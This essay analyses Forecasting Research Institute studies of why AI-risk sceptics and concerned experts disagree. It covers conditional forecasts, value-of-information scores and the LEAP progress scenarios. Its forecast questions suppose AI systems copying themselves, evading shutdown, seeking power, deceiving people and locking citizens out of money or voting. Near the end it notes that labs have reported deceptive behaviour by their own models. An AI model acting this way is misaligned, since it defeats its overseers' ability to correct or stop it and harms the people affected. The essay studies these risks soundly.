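| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 5.4% |
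| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | −2.0% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.0% |
| AI autonomously and intentionally sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.0% |
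| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| The US and China join a well-funded international body for AI safety | 25% | 17% | 15% | 0.1% | −0.9% |

*Alignment* means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The evaluators in the third row are METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group.

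Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person. In the third row, the concerned camp's 25% is the same as its original baseline, even though the finding would make some members more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived early, and others less worried, because evaluators would have caught it in time.

Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned participants, this was the question about alignment researchers, which had a POM VOI of 2.4% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it wouldn't change their estimates. One of the sceptics, whom FRI calls Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views would matter only if the reasons for it were good. The sceptics' most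 informative question was the one about superforecasters, which had a POM VOI of 1.15% for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant to copy their peers. More likely, participants thought that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, those people would have seen evidence that would convince the participants too. Even so, the median sceptic expected to reach only 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%, although nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters themselves.

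Apart from their peers' opinions, the concerned camp mostly wanted to know about progress on alignment, while the sceptics mostly wanted to know about lethal technology and AI systems seizing power. Many other questions had no value to the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the public data and code for the project, includes Eve, a sceptic whose initial estimate was 3%. She saw a 15% chance that, by 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate would stay at 3% whether or not this happened.

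### Why the best question would remove so little

FRI illustrates an ideal question with two invented people, one who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree about catastrophe only because one gives explosive growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Finding out whether that growth happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

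The real camps also disagreed about near-term events, sometimes as strongly as these two people. The concerned camp put the chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities in the third row at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. But even if the evaluators did find them, the camps' median estimates of catastrophe would still be far apart, at 25% and 1%. On all 37 questions, the concerned camp's median estimate of catastrophe given a positive answer was at least 13 times the sceptics'. The estimates were closest in percentage points, at 2% and 0.1%, if a theoretical solution to alignment were found, but both camps gave that only a 5% chance.

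The evaluators' question was still the best that FRI found for reducing disagreement. One of its two versions was the most helpful question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The median pair is Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%, who start 22.7 percentage points apart.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
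| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI's method of combining their probabilities gives the finding a 22% chance. Weighting the two gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. On FRI's logarithmic measure, their disagreement would fall by 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, apparently by taking 5.35% of 22.7.)

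If evaluators found the abilities, both Blake and Yael would become more worried, and the gap between their forecasts would widen. The expected reduction in the gap comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. But Yael should not expect a reduction, because by Yael's own probabilities the average gap stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks only when the calculation also includes Blake's lower probability that evaluators will find the abilities.

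The question about alignment researchers would have the opposite effect. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers became much less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who puts it at one in a billion, would not change that estimate in either case. Since both expect that the researchers won't become much less worried, they should probably expect their estimates to end up further apart.

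Sceptics who think the risk is very low can't also expect alarming evidence without contradicting themselves, so their reactions to such evidence have little effect on these averages. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but sees only a 1% chance of that finding. FRI recalculated how much the sceptics would learn using the concerned camp's probability for each event. The question about evaluators then became more than a hundred times as informative for the median sceptic. The camps therefore also disagree about how much the sceptics are likely to learn by 2030.

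These figures describe one question at a time, and FRI didn't ask what participants would believe if several warning signs appeared together, which might change their estimates far more. FRI may also have missed better questions. The concerned median fell by five points during the project, partly because of news about policy, while the expected reduction from the best question was one point. Yet when FRI asked about the US government adopting at least four proposed AI policies by 2030, the concerned camp's medians were 20% if it did and about 23% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent with how strongly some participants reacted to mere signs of political interest.

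The forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned camp's median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour on a more careful version of the question, the median was 17%, below their baseline, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With eleven people in each camp, FRI could not reliably rank most of its questions. The 5% figure is therefore rough, but the camps' conditional forecasts were so far apart that better measurement is unlikely to make any of these questions ideal.

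### Effort, misunderstanding and shared evidence

Low effort is unlikely to explain the gap, because the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned camp, and their median still rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

Misunderstanding is harder to rule out, though both sides could describe each other's main arguments. After the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants explained the sceptics' case well, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to cut corners. They could also describe *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would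 all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned camp's arguments left out the first one on that camp's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The institute itself judged whether the summaries matched, and people can repeat an argument without understanding its appeal. The survey is therefore good evidence that both camps had heard the main arguments, but weaker evidence that they understood why the other side found them convincing.

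They also had access to much of the same evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that seems to rule out lasting disagreement in such cases. It applies to perfectly rational people who start with the same *priors*, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. If their rationality and current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be identical. The participants' estimates remained far apart, so at least one of these conditions did not hold. The paper notes that identical priors are an especially doubtful assumption.

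Forecasters with different priors may stay apart even if they agree completely about the evidence. Suppose one person starts at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The first should move to 77% and the second to 1%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76, although they interpreted the evidence identically. Moving the second person to 25% would take evidence 333 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

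Different priors can't fully explain the gap, because the participants also disagreed about what the evidence meant. A finding of dangerous abilities would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten but leave the concerned group's median unchanged. The two camps had different ideas of how a catastrophe would unfold and which events would be signs of it.

Different values seem a less likely cause. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI by prominent guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, concludes that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their forecasts, ideas of cause and effect, and understanding of intelligence and control, rather than in their morals. The study covers what people say in public, which may not be what convinced them, but FRI's participants fit the pattern. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. One thought governments should respond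 the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

### A thousand years

The camps largely agreed about whether AI would become powerful by 2100, at least under one definition. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by then AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically important fields. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the final medians imply that the risk once it arrives is about 23% for the concerned camp and 0.13% for the sceptics. Disagreement about whether such AI will arrive by 2100 therefore explains almost none of the gap.

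The two groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned forecasters and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, while the concerned group gave 4%. James, a sceptic, said the answer would have been substantially different if the question had been about later centuries.

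At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters caused by AI or by people using it. These included extinction, the loss of at least half the population, and a collapse in well-being in which the median person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
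| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics gave such an outcome a 30% chance and the other camp gave it 40%. (The sceptics' medians for the three separate periods add up to nearly 40%, but medians for separate periods needn't sum to the median for the whole.) Rosenberg and colleagues regard these forecasts as substantial evidence that the camps disagree less over longer periods and about a broader set of harms.

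But FRI changed both the period and the outcome. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including the milder disasters while keeping the 2100 deadline reduced the ratio to under five, and extending the deadline to a thousand years reduced it to 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore came from including milder disasters. In percentage points, however, including them widened the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrowed it to 10. FRI did not ask for the probability of extinction alone over a thousand years, so the sceptics may still think extinction very unlikely however long AI has to cause it.

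Their other answers suggest that this is possible. The concerned camp gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave about 0.02%. But the sceptics thought a collapse in well-being slightly more likely than the concerned camp did. They also gave only a 13.5% chance to the best outcome, in which AI causes no great disaster and the median person rates their life above 8 out of 10, compared with the concerned camp's 38%. The sceptics put more probability on a future in which people's lives are only moderately good.

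Part of the disagreement about extinction is about what an AI would want. Gus thought that a sentient AI could have any attitude from benevolence to hatred, and put the chance that it would aim at human extinction at 15%. Gus suspected that several other sceptics would find even that high. Many concerned participants thought an AI might kill people without hating them, either because they competed with it for resources or threatened its plans, or as a side effect of using up the planet.

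### Where the burden of proof lies

Teshi, a concerned participant, described two ways of reasoning about the risk. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply their probabilities. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With made-up numbers, four necessary steps to disaster at 20% each give a risk of 0.16%. Three necessary conditions for survival at 90% each give a 73% chance of survival, and so a risk of 27%. Both calculations are valid if their inputs are right, and neither uses extreme inputs, but their results are about as far apart as the two camps' forecasts.

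The sceptics treated survival as the normal outcome, pointing out that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of theory often turn out to be wrong. The concerned camp treated disaster as normal once machines far exceed human ability. They pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

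Rosenberg and colleagues infer that the camps' outlooks differ on more than AI, including in how far they trust arguments with many theoretical steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned this. One wrote that we can't call it a general outlook until we know whether the concerned camp reasons the same way about other subjects, because they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the concerned camp's position forces them to rely on theory. AI has never killed everyone, so a sceptic can cite the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why it would happen.

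A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned camp's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. This reader also thought that the argument's failure to persuade the sceptics was strong evidence against it, since most of them had excellent forecasting records. That inference depends on skill at short-run questions carrying over to this one. The evidence is also weaker than it would be from people with no prior view, because FRI had chosen the sceptics partly for the low estimates they gave in the tournament.

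A difference in outlook fits the participants' written reasoning better than low effort or ignorance of the arguments does. But this explanation comes from reading what they wrote about AI, and FRI did not measure how they reason about other subjects.

### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues proposed that participants in the 2022 tournament may have failed to agree because they were *boundedly rational*, meaning that they had limited time and attention and relied on mental shortcuts. Four months of argument should have brought ideal reasoners' estimates closer together, but boundedly rational people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The prospect of being publicly wrong discourages this habit on a question about next year. Forecasters don't face that prospect any time soon when they estimate a risk for 2100.

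Two findings from the tournament are consistent with this explanation. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in twenty years should give moderate forecasts for the next few years and high ones for the century. People who mostly talk to colleagues who share their fears may honestly overestimate how common those fears are. Neither finding shows directly that anyone searched for evidence selectively. The sceptics' forecasts for 2100 won't be tested soon either, so selective searching could also have kept their estimates low.

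The 2023 participants don't clearly fit the pattern, either. The concerned camp often gave far higher near-term forecasts than the sceptics, and if those forecasts are too high, the camp will find out fairly soon. For example, it gave a 17% chance, and the sceptics 3%, that by 2030 an AI system would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days.

Opponents in other research projects also often keep their views after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after taking part in such projects. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, though many better understood where each theory held. Scholars in these projects can run a study together and argue about its results, whereas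 FRI's participants had no experiment to run and could only exchange arguments and wait for news.

### Outlook or expertise?

FRI formed the camps from people who already disagreed, so their members differed in several ways. Most of the sceptics were generalists with proven forecasting records. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and many came through Open Philanthropy or the effective altruism movement. They could have given higher estimates because they knew more about AI, because they trusted theory more, or because they had spent years among people who shared their fears. We can't separate these explanations by comparing the two medians.

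Even the personality differences that FRI noticed are hard to interpret. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious, or just that the concerned participants had busier jobs.

The selection of participants may also have made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament with people who were more worried about AI, and had still given estimates below 1%. Anyone persuaded by those discussions would not have qualified for the sceptical group. FRI's result is therefore good evidence that committed sceptics are hard to persuade, but weaker evidence of how an undecided person would respond to the same eight weeks of discussion.

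The sceptics included two domain experts, and some concerned participants had good forecasting records. These people could help separate the effects of knowledge and outlook, but there were too few of them for a useful comparison. A larger study could recruit equal numbers of worried and unworried people from both professions and also ask them all about a second disputed subject. If the worried participants trusted long theoretical arguments on that subject too, whatever their profession, the case for a general difference in outlook would be much stronger.

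## Which near-term events would change the estimates most?

The best question from the 2023 collaboration would have removed only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. In a separate project from May 2022 to October 2023, FRI looked instead for events that would most inform forecasters' own estimates. McCaslin and colleagues (August 2024) interviewed people one at a time about what would change their minds, turned the answers into forecasting questions, and asked two small groups to rate them. They call the method *conditional trees* because each interview produces a diagram that branches on whether each event happens, and each branch ends in a probability of extinction. The ultimate question, U, was whether AI would help cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100.

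### From an interview to a question

Of the 24 interviewees, 21 were experts, mostly in AI safety or machine learning, and three were superforecasters. FRI found the experts through its funders and own contacts. It had hoped for a mix of opinions, but 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the questions mostly reflect what people worried about extinction would watch for.

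Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for the person's baseline estimate, P(U), and then for events by 2030 that would raise it a lot. Interviewees had to believe each event was at least 10% likely, a rule meant to exclude dramatic but improbable ones. They chose their best idea, or combined several, and gave a new estimate of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewer then moved on to 2050 and 2070, following a single path towards greater danger. People who expected powerful AI sooner could choose earlier dates, and some who started with very high estimates looked instead for events that would lower them. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

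On average, the events the experts chose multiplied their estimates by 1.9. The interviewers felt people still favoured dramatic, improbable events, and regretted not asking how likely each one was.

FRI's staff then had to make the ideas precise enough to judge. One expert had imagined AI putting large numbers of people on some kind of blacklist, with serious harm and an inadequate response. This became the lockout question, for which any one of five events in a single country by 2030 is enough:

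- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from their money for a year, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP.
- They prevent at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a democracy's national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.
- They restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.
- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

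The final wording drops the harm and the poor response. A commenter on the Manifold prediction market *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* thought the criteria fell far short of real disempowerment, which sounded more like AI taking over a national government. Ordinary events could meet the first threshold. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 on suspicion of financial crime, which would be over 1% of the population if each account had a different owner. If automated fraud checks did the same and the accounts stayed frozen for a year, the question would resolve yes.

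McCaslin and colleagues describe the result as 75 resolvable questions, though their own list marks about 15 of these as never completed.

### Who rated the questions

Forecasting 75 questions carefully, at 20 minutes each, would have taken a person 25 hours, so eight superforecasters first screened them, spending about a minute on each. All eight were sceptics who had taken part in the 2023 collaboration and put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% or less. Five FRI staff and collaborators who knew the experts' views well did the screening in the experts' place.

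The researchers kept eleven questions, including two drawn at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half, and added two popular ones from Metaculus. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven concerned experts answered three or six questions each, so only four to six experts rated each question. A later survey of the superforecasters added two questions from the interviews and eight from forecasting websites. The superforecasters' average baseline in the main survey was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

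The table gives the averages for six questions. POM VOI is the value of learning a question's answer compared with the value of learning whether extinction will occur.

| Event | Superforecasters' P(c) | Relative risk | POM VOI | Experts' P(c) | Relative risk | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
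| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| By 2030, a panel judges that extinction-level pathogens will become feasible and cheap | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
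| No aligned general AI exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

The superforecasters mostly valued questions about visible harm or the means of causing it. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament had doubted that AI would have a practical way to kill everyone, and the pathogen question directly addresses that doubt. The experts cared more about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. They gave their second-highest rating, 10.19%, to a scenario in which the world has spent a trillion dollars on computing for machine learning, experts consider alignment difficult and the US Congress pays little attention to it.

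Forecasters seem to disagree about what it would mean if no aligned general AI existed by 2070. To qualify, a system has to do well on tests of general knowledge, programming and alignment, and leading safety researchers have to be convinced that it isn't merely pretending to be aligned. There could be no such system because AI never became capable enough, or because it became capable but nobody could trust it. The experts would raise their estimates of extinction by half on average, so they seem to have had the second possibility in mind. The superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, which would widen the gap between the two groups. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AI as a sign that there was no general AI at all.

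The experts also expected to learn much more from the later questions. Their average POM VOI was 5.9% for questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070, compared with 0.63% for those that resolve by 2030. This difference is statistically significant (p = .043) and doesn't depend on any single question or respondent. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed, at 1.5% and 1.2% for the questions from the interviews. If the experts are right about how much they would learn, they are unlikely to learn much about the risk from any single event on the 2030 list.

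The direction of a change may also depend on the kind of event. The experts would become almost twice as worried after a lockout, whereas the concerned camp in the 2023 collaboration, which shared many members with this group, said it would become less worried after a series of AI disasters that killed people or did great damage. In a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the experts might not expect an administrative failure to alarm governments into acting, or might think it especially hard to recover from. The contrast could also be due to chance, because there were so few respondents.

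### One answer can make an average

The superforecasters' average relative risk of 13.4 for the lockout question comes almost entirely from one forecaster, whose estimate would rise a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven have an average relative risk of about 1, and one of them would become less worried.

The same person's POM VOI of 25% also accounts for most of the question's score. Without it, the other seven would average about 0.5%, well below the pathogen question's 1.37%. The question about a million deaths also tops the superforecasters' list because of one person's strong opinion. Across the interview questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters' average relative risk was 3.6, but the middle half of their answers lay between 1 and 1.5. A typical superforecaster would therefore raise their estimate by no more than half if one of these events happened.

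McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real minority in a larger population. That is a fair reason to keep the answer, since policymakers should probably know if one superforecaster in eight would become a hundred times more worried after a lockout. But one person is very weak evidence that such a minority exists. The outlier gave the lockout a 0.5% chance, while the other seven gave it 18% on average, so the outlier may just have imagined a far more sinister event than the others did.

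After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference in POM VOI between any two questions within the 2030 set or the later set, for either group. The order of each group's ranking is therefore mostly guesswork. Agreement among respondents is a more useful guide. The pathogen question was the 2030 question that the superforecasters most agreed was informative, even though nobody gave it more than 5.2%. Among the later questions, the result for the one about disabling a power-seeking AI was the most stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers.

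Another reason for caution is that the superforecasters' scores were inconsistent over time. They rated most of these questions twice, first in the one-minute screening and again about two months later. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between an individual's first and second POM VOI scores was 0.03, practically zero. Every superforecaster gave the revenue question a score of zero in the screening, yet it finished second among the 2030 questions. The person behind the lockout result had scored that question, with identical wording, at 1.8% in the screening. Their score for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, although FRI had finished writing that question between the two ratings.

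The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but this may not mean the answers were reliable. A single extreme answer repeated in both rounds can produce a correlation that high, and one respondent rated the question about a million deaths far above everything else both times. For most of the other later questions, the correlations were only between 0.1 and 0.4.

A minute may be too short for a question like this, or people's answers might have changed just as much between two 20-minute sessions, a comparison FRI didn't run. Either way, the screening was a poor method for deciding which questions deserved more attention. It eliminated the question about a million deaths, which received the superforecasters' highest rating after FRI restored it in the later survey. The screening had ranked questions by the superforecasters' median VOI, which one person's very high estimate barely affects,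 while the final ratings used the mean.

The stand-ins did no better at predicting what the experts would find informative by 2030, and their rankings were opposite to the experts'. One of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. Many of the questions FRI rejected might have done better than the ones it kept.

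### Are these better than popular questions?

Interviews and careful question-writing take a lot of work, so FRI compared the questions they produced with existing ones. It chose ten from Metaculus and Manifold, mainly by how many people had answered them. They included whether AI would be able to make a good full-length film on request by 2028 and whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess.

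The superforecasters rated nine of the thirteen interview questions as more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not significant (p = .10). The film and chess questions both scored 0.00%, so their outcomes should barely change the superforecasters' estimates of extinction.

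The factor of nine depends partly on the single hundredfold answer. Without that answer, it would be about six, which is still a large advantage. A bigger problem is that the two sets of questions were selected differently. The interview questions were chosen through a search for informative questions, however unreliable, while the website questions only had to be popular. People answer questions on these sites because they find them interesting or important, and FRI acknowledges that nobody was trying to make the questions informative about extinction. FRI had collected 265 website questions on AI, and comparing the interview questions with the most informative of those would have been a harder test of whether the interviews were worthwhile.

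The experts might have judged the comparison differently. They rated only two of the popular questions, but one of those, about whether a machine would match graduate students in an exam before 2040, scored 4.19%, which placed it third among the thirteen questions they saw and ahead of the one about a power-seeking AI.

The interviews did raise subjects that got little attention on the websites. Alignment and harm from AI made up 40% of the topic labels that FRI gave the interview questions, but 19% of those for the website questions. One researcher judged that existing questions mostly or fully covered only two of 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment. This was one person's judgement, but it suggests that popular questions leave out much of what worries experts. FRI thinks language models or paid crowds could make the process cheaper by writing or screening the questions.

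### Several warning signs at once

Ratings of single questions can't be multiplied together when the warning signs overlap, so early in 2024 FRI asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of yes-or-no answers to four questions: the lockout, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Seven people gave each combination a probability, with the sixteen adding up to 100%, and estimated the chance of extinction if that combination occurred.

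The simplest version of the tree uses only the pathogens and the million deaths. It starts with a 0.94% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, in which case the estimate rises to 6.21%, or 6.6 times the starting figure. If neither happens, the estimate falls to about half the starting figure. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives 0.18%, so the branch where both happen contains nearly a fifth of the total risk.

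In the full tree, the estimate rises by a factor of 10.7, to about 10%, if all four events happen. If none happens, it falls to 0.3 times its starting value, or roughly 0.3%. Even if AI had locked people out of public life, killed a million people and tried to gain power, and deadly pathogens were cheap to obtain, these superforecasters' average estimate would still be lower than the 16.8% the experts had already given in the main survey.

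All four events together have a smaller effect than the lockout alone, which had a relative risk of 13.4, probably mainly because FRI calculated the two figures differently. For the single questions, it averaged each person's relative risk. For the tree, it averaged the probabilities first and then divided. Suppose one person would go from 0.1% to 10% and another would stay at 4%. Their relative risks, 100 and 1, average 50.5, but their average probability rises only from 2.05% to 7%, a factor of 3.4. The first method gives a very sceptical person as much influence as anyone else, while the second depends mostly on whoever has the highest estimates.

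The tree's starting figure is also nearly four times the 0.25% from the main survey. Two of the seven people had raised their estimates since then, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and the second accounts for most of the increase. The other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have reacted to recent events or to the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.

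The averaging probably raised the tree's total too, because FRI averaged the probabilities of the scenarios separately from the estimates of extinction within them. For example, one forecaster might give an event a 0.5% chance and put extinction at 10% if it happened, while another might give it 20% and put extinction at 0.1%. The probability that the event happens and extinction follows is 0.05% for the first and 0.02% for the second. Averaging their answers separately gives about 10% for the event and 5% for extinction after it. The combined probability is then about 0.5%, roughly ten times the higher of their own figures. The changes that FRI reports imply that the seven people's own baselines averaged no more than about 0.8%, so the method seems to have raised the total slightly, though it could have distorted individual branches much more.

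### Larger groups, and the first deadlines

In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question and four of the indicators on Metaculus, along with matching conditional questions, and posted similar questions on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The four indicators were the lockout, the revenue, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. The researchers had suspected that people might not enjoy answering such technical questions, and few people have answered them.

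The ultimate question has attracted the most interest. On Metaculus, 44 people had answered it by January 2025, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. By October 2025, the question's page, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), posted by the user lbiii, showed 76 forecasters and a combined estimate of 2%. The typical forecaster there is closer to the study's superforecasters than to its experts, but the January mean implies that a minority gave very high estimates.

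Fewer people have forecast the indicators. In January 2025, the 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put the probability at 7.9%, half the superforecasters' average. Five traders on Manifold put it at 34% in December 2025, close to the experts' figure. The 29 forecasters on Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) gave a 40% probability in September 2025, after their estimate moved 21 percentage points in a week. In October 2024, a dozen people on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* put the probability at 70%, well above the estimates of both groups in the study.

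The fourth indicator is a different question on Metaculus than it was in the study. The study asked whether AI would kill more than a million people *and* the response would be inadequate, which the superforecasters thought 6% likely. The Metaculus question assumes the deaths have happened and asks only whether the response would be insufficient. Its 22 forecasters put that at 69% in December 2024, which can't be compared with the 6% because it leaves out how likely the deaths are.

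None of these forecasts tests the study's main result, because P(c) alone doesn't show how much an event would change anyone's mind. The conditional questions could test it. In May 2026, Manifold's showed a 34% chance of extinction after a lockout and 8% without one, but they had only two traders, so they add very little to the answers of eight superforecasters and a handful of experts.

All four indicators were still unresolved on Manifold at that time. The lockout and revenue questions run until 2030 and the other two until 2050, so none could have resolved by December 2026 unless the answer became clear early. The full list of 75 includes one question with a 2026 deadline, about AI systems writing academic reviews and commercial apps without human help, and four labelled 2027. FRI didn't put these on the two websites, and several depend on surveys or expert panels that someone would have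 to organise.

One of the thirteen rated questions, on deceptive AI by 2030, may already have an answer. It can resolve as yes in three ways, one of which is a top laboratory publicly reporting that a state-of-the-art system it created behaved deceptively. Leading developers have since published tests in which their own models deceived people, so on a literal reading the answer is yes. The experts had given a yes a 66% chance and the superforecasters 32%. The experts' average relative risk was only 1.1, while the superforecasters' was 3.2, so on paper the sceptical superforecasters should now be noticeably more worried.

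## How do the estimates change under different assumptions about AI progress?

FRI's more recent surveys use a second style of conditional forecast, which fixes a whole scenario instead of one event. They describe how capable AI will be in 2030 and ask forecasters to take the description as given, which avoids having to combine the effects of many overlapping warning signs. The outcome they ask about is a global catastrophe rather than extinction, meaning that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, so the probabilities are higher than the same forecasters would give for extinction.

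### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its launch in June 2025 with 339 experts, about 40% in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. FRI looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

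| By the end of 2030 | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | Automated laboratories quickly improve things like solar cells | AI does years of research in months or even days |
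| Household robots | They can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They can do it in any American home as well as most people | They can also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

In the scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it is about as reliable as a professional was in 2025 and costs no more than that person's pay. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so a forecaster who assumes rapid progress still has to guess how much laws, habits and technical difficulties would limit its use.

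Respondents pick the scenario that fits best overall, so "rapid" includes worlds where progress goes far beyond its description, and "slow" includes worlds where progress stops. Experts may reasonably disagree about which label fits uneven progress, such as a world where AI can do years of research in days by 2030 but robots still struggle with dishwashers.

METR (2025) tried a narrower condition in a pilot that FRI helped to design. It asked forecasters to assume that AI progress became three times as fast, measured by *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It then asked about disasters on the scale of COVID and about unprecedented rises or falls in the world's energy use. This condition is easier to measure than LEAP's scenarios, but it gives forecasters less information about what the AI systems could do.

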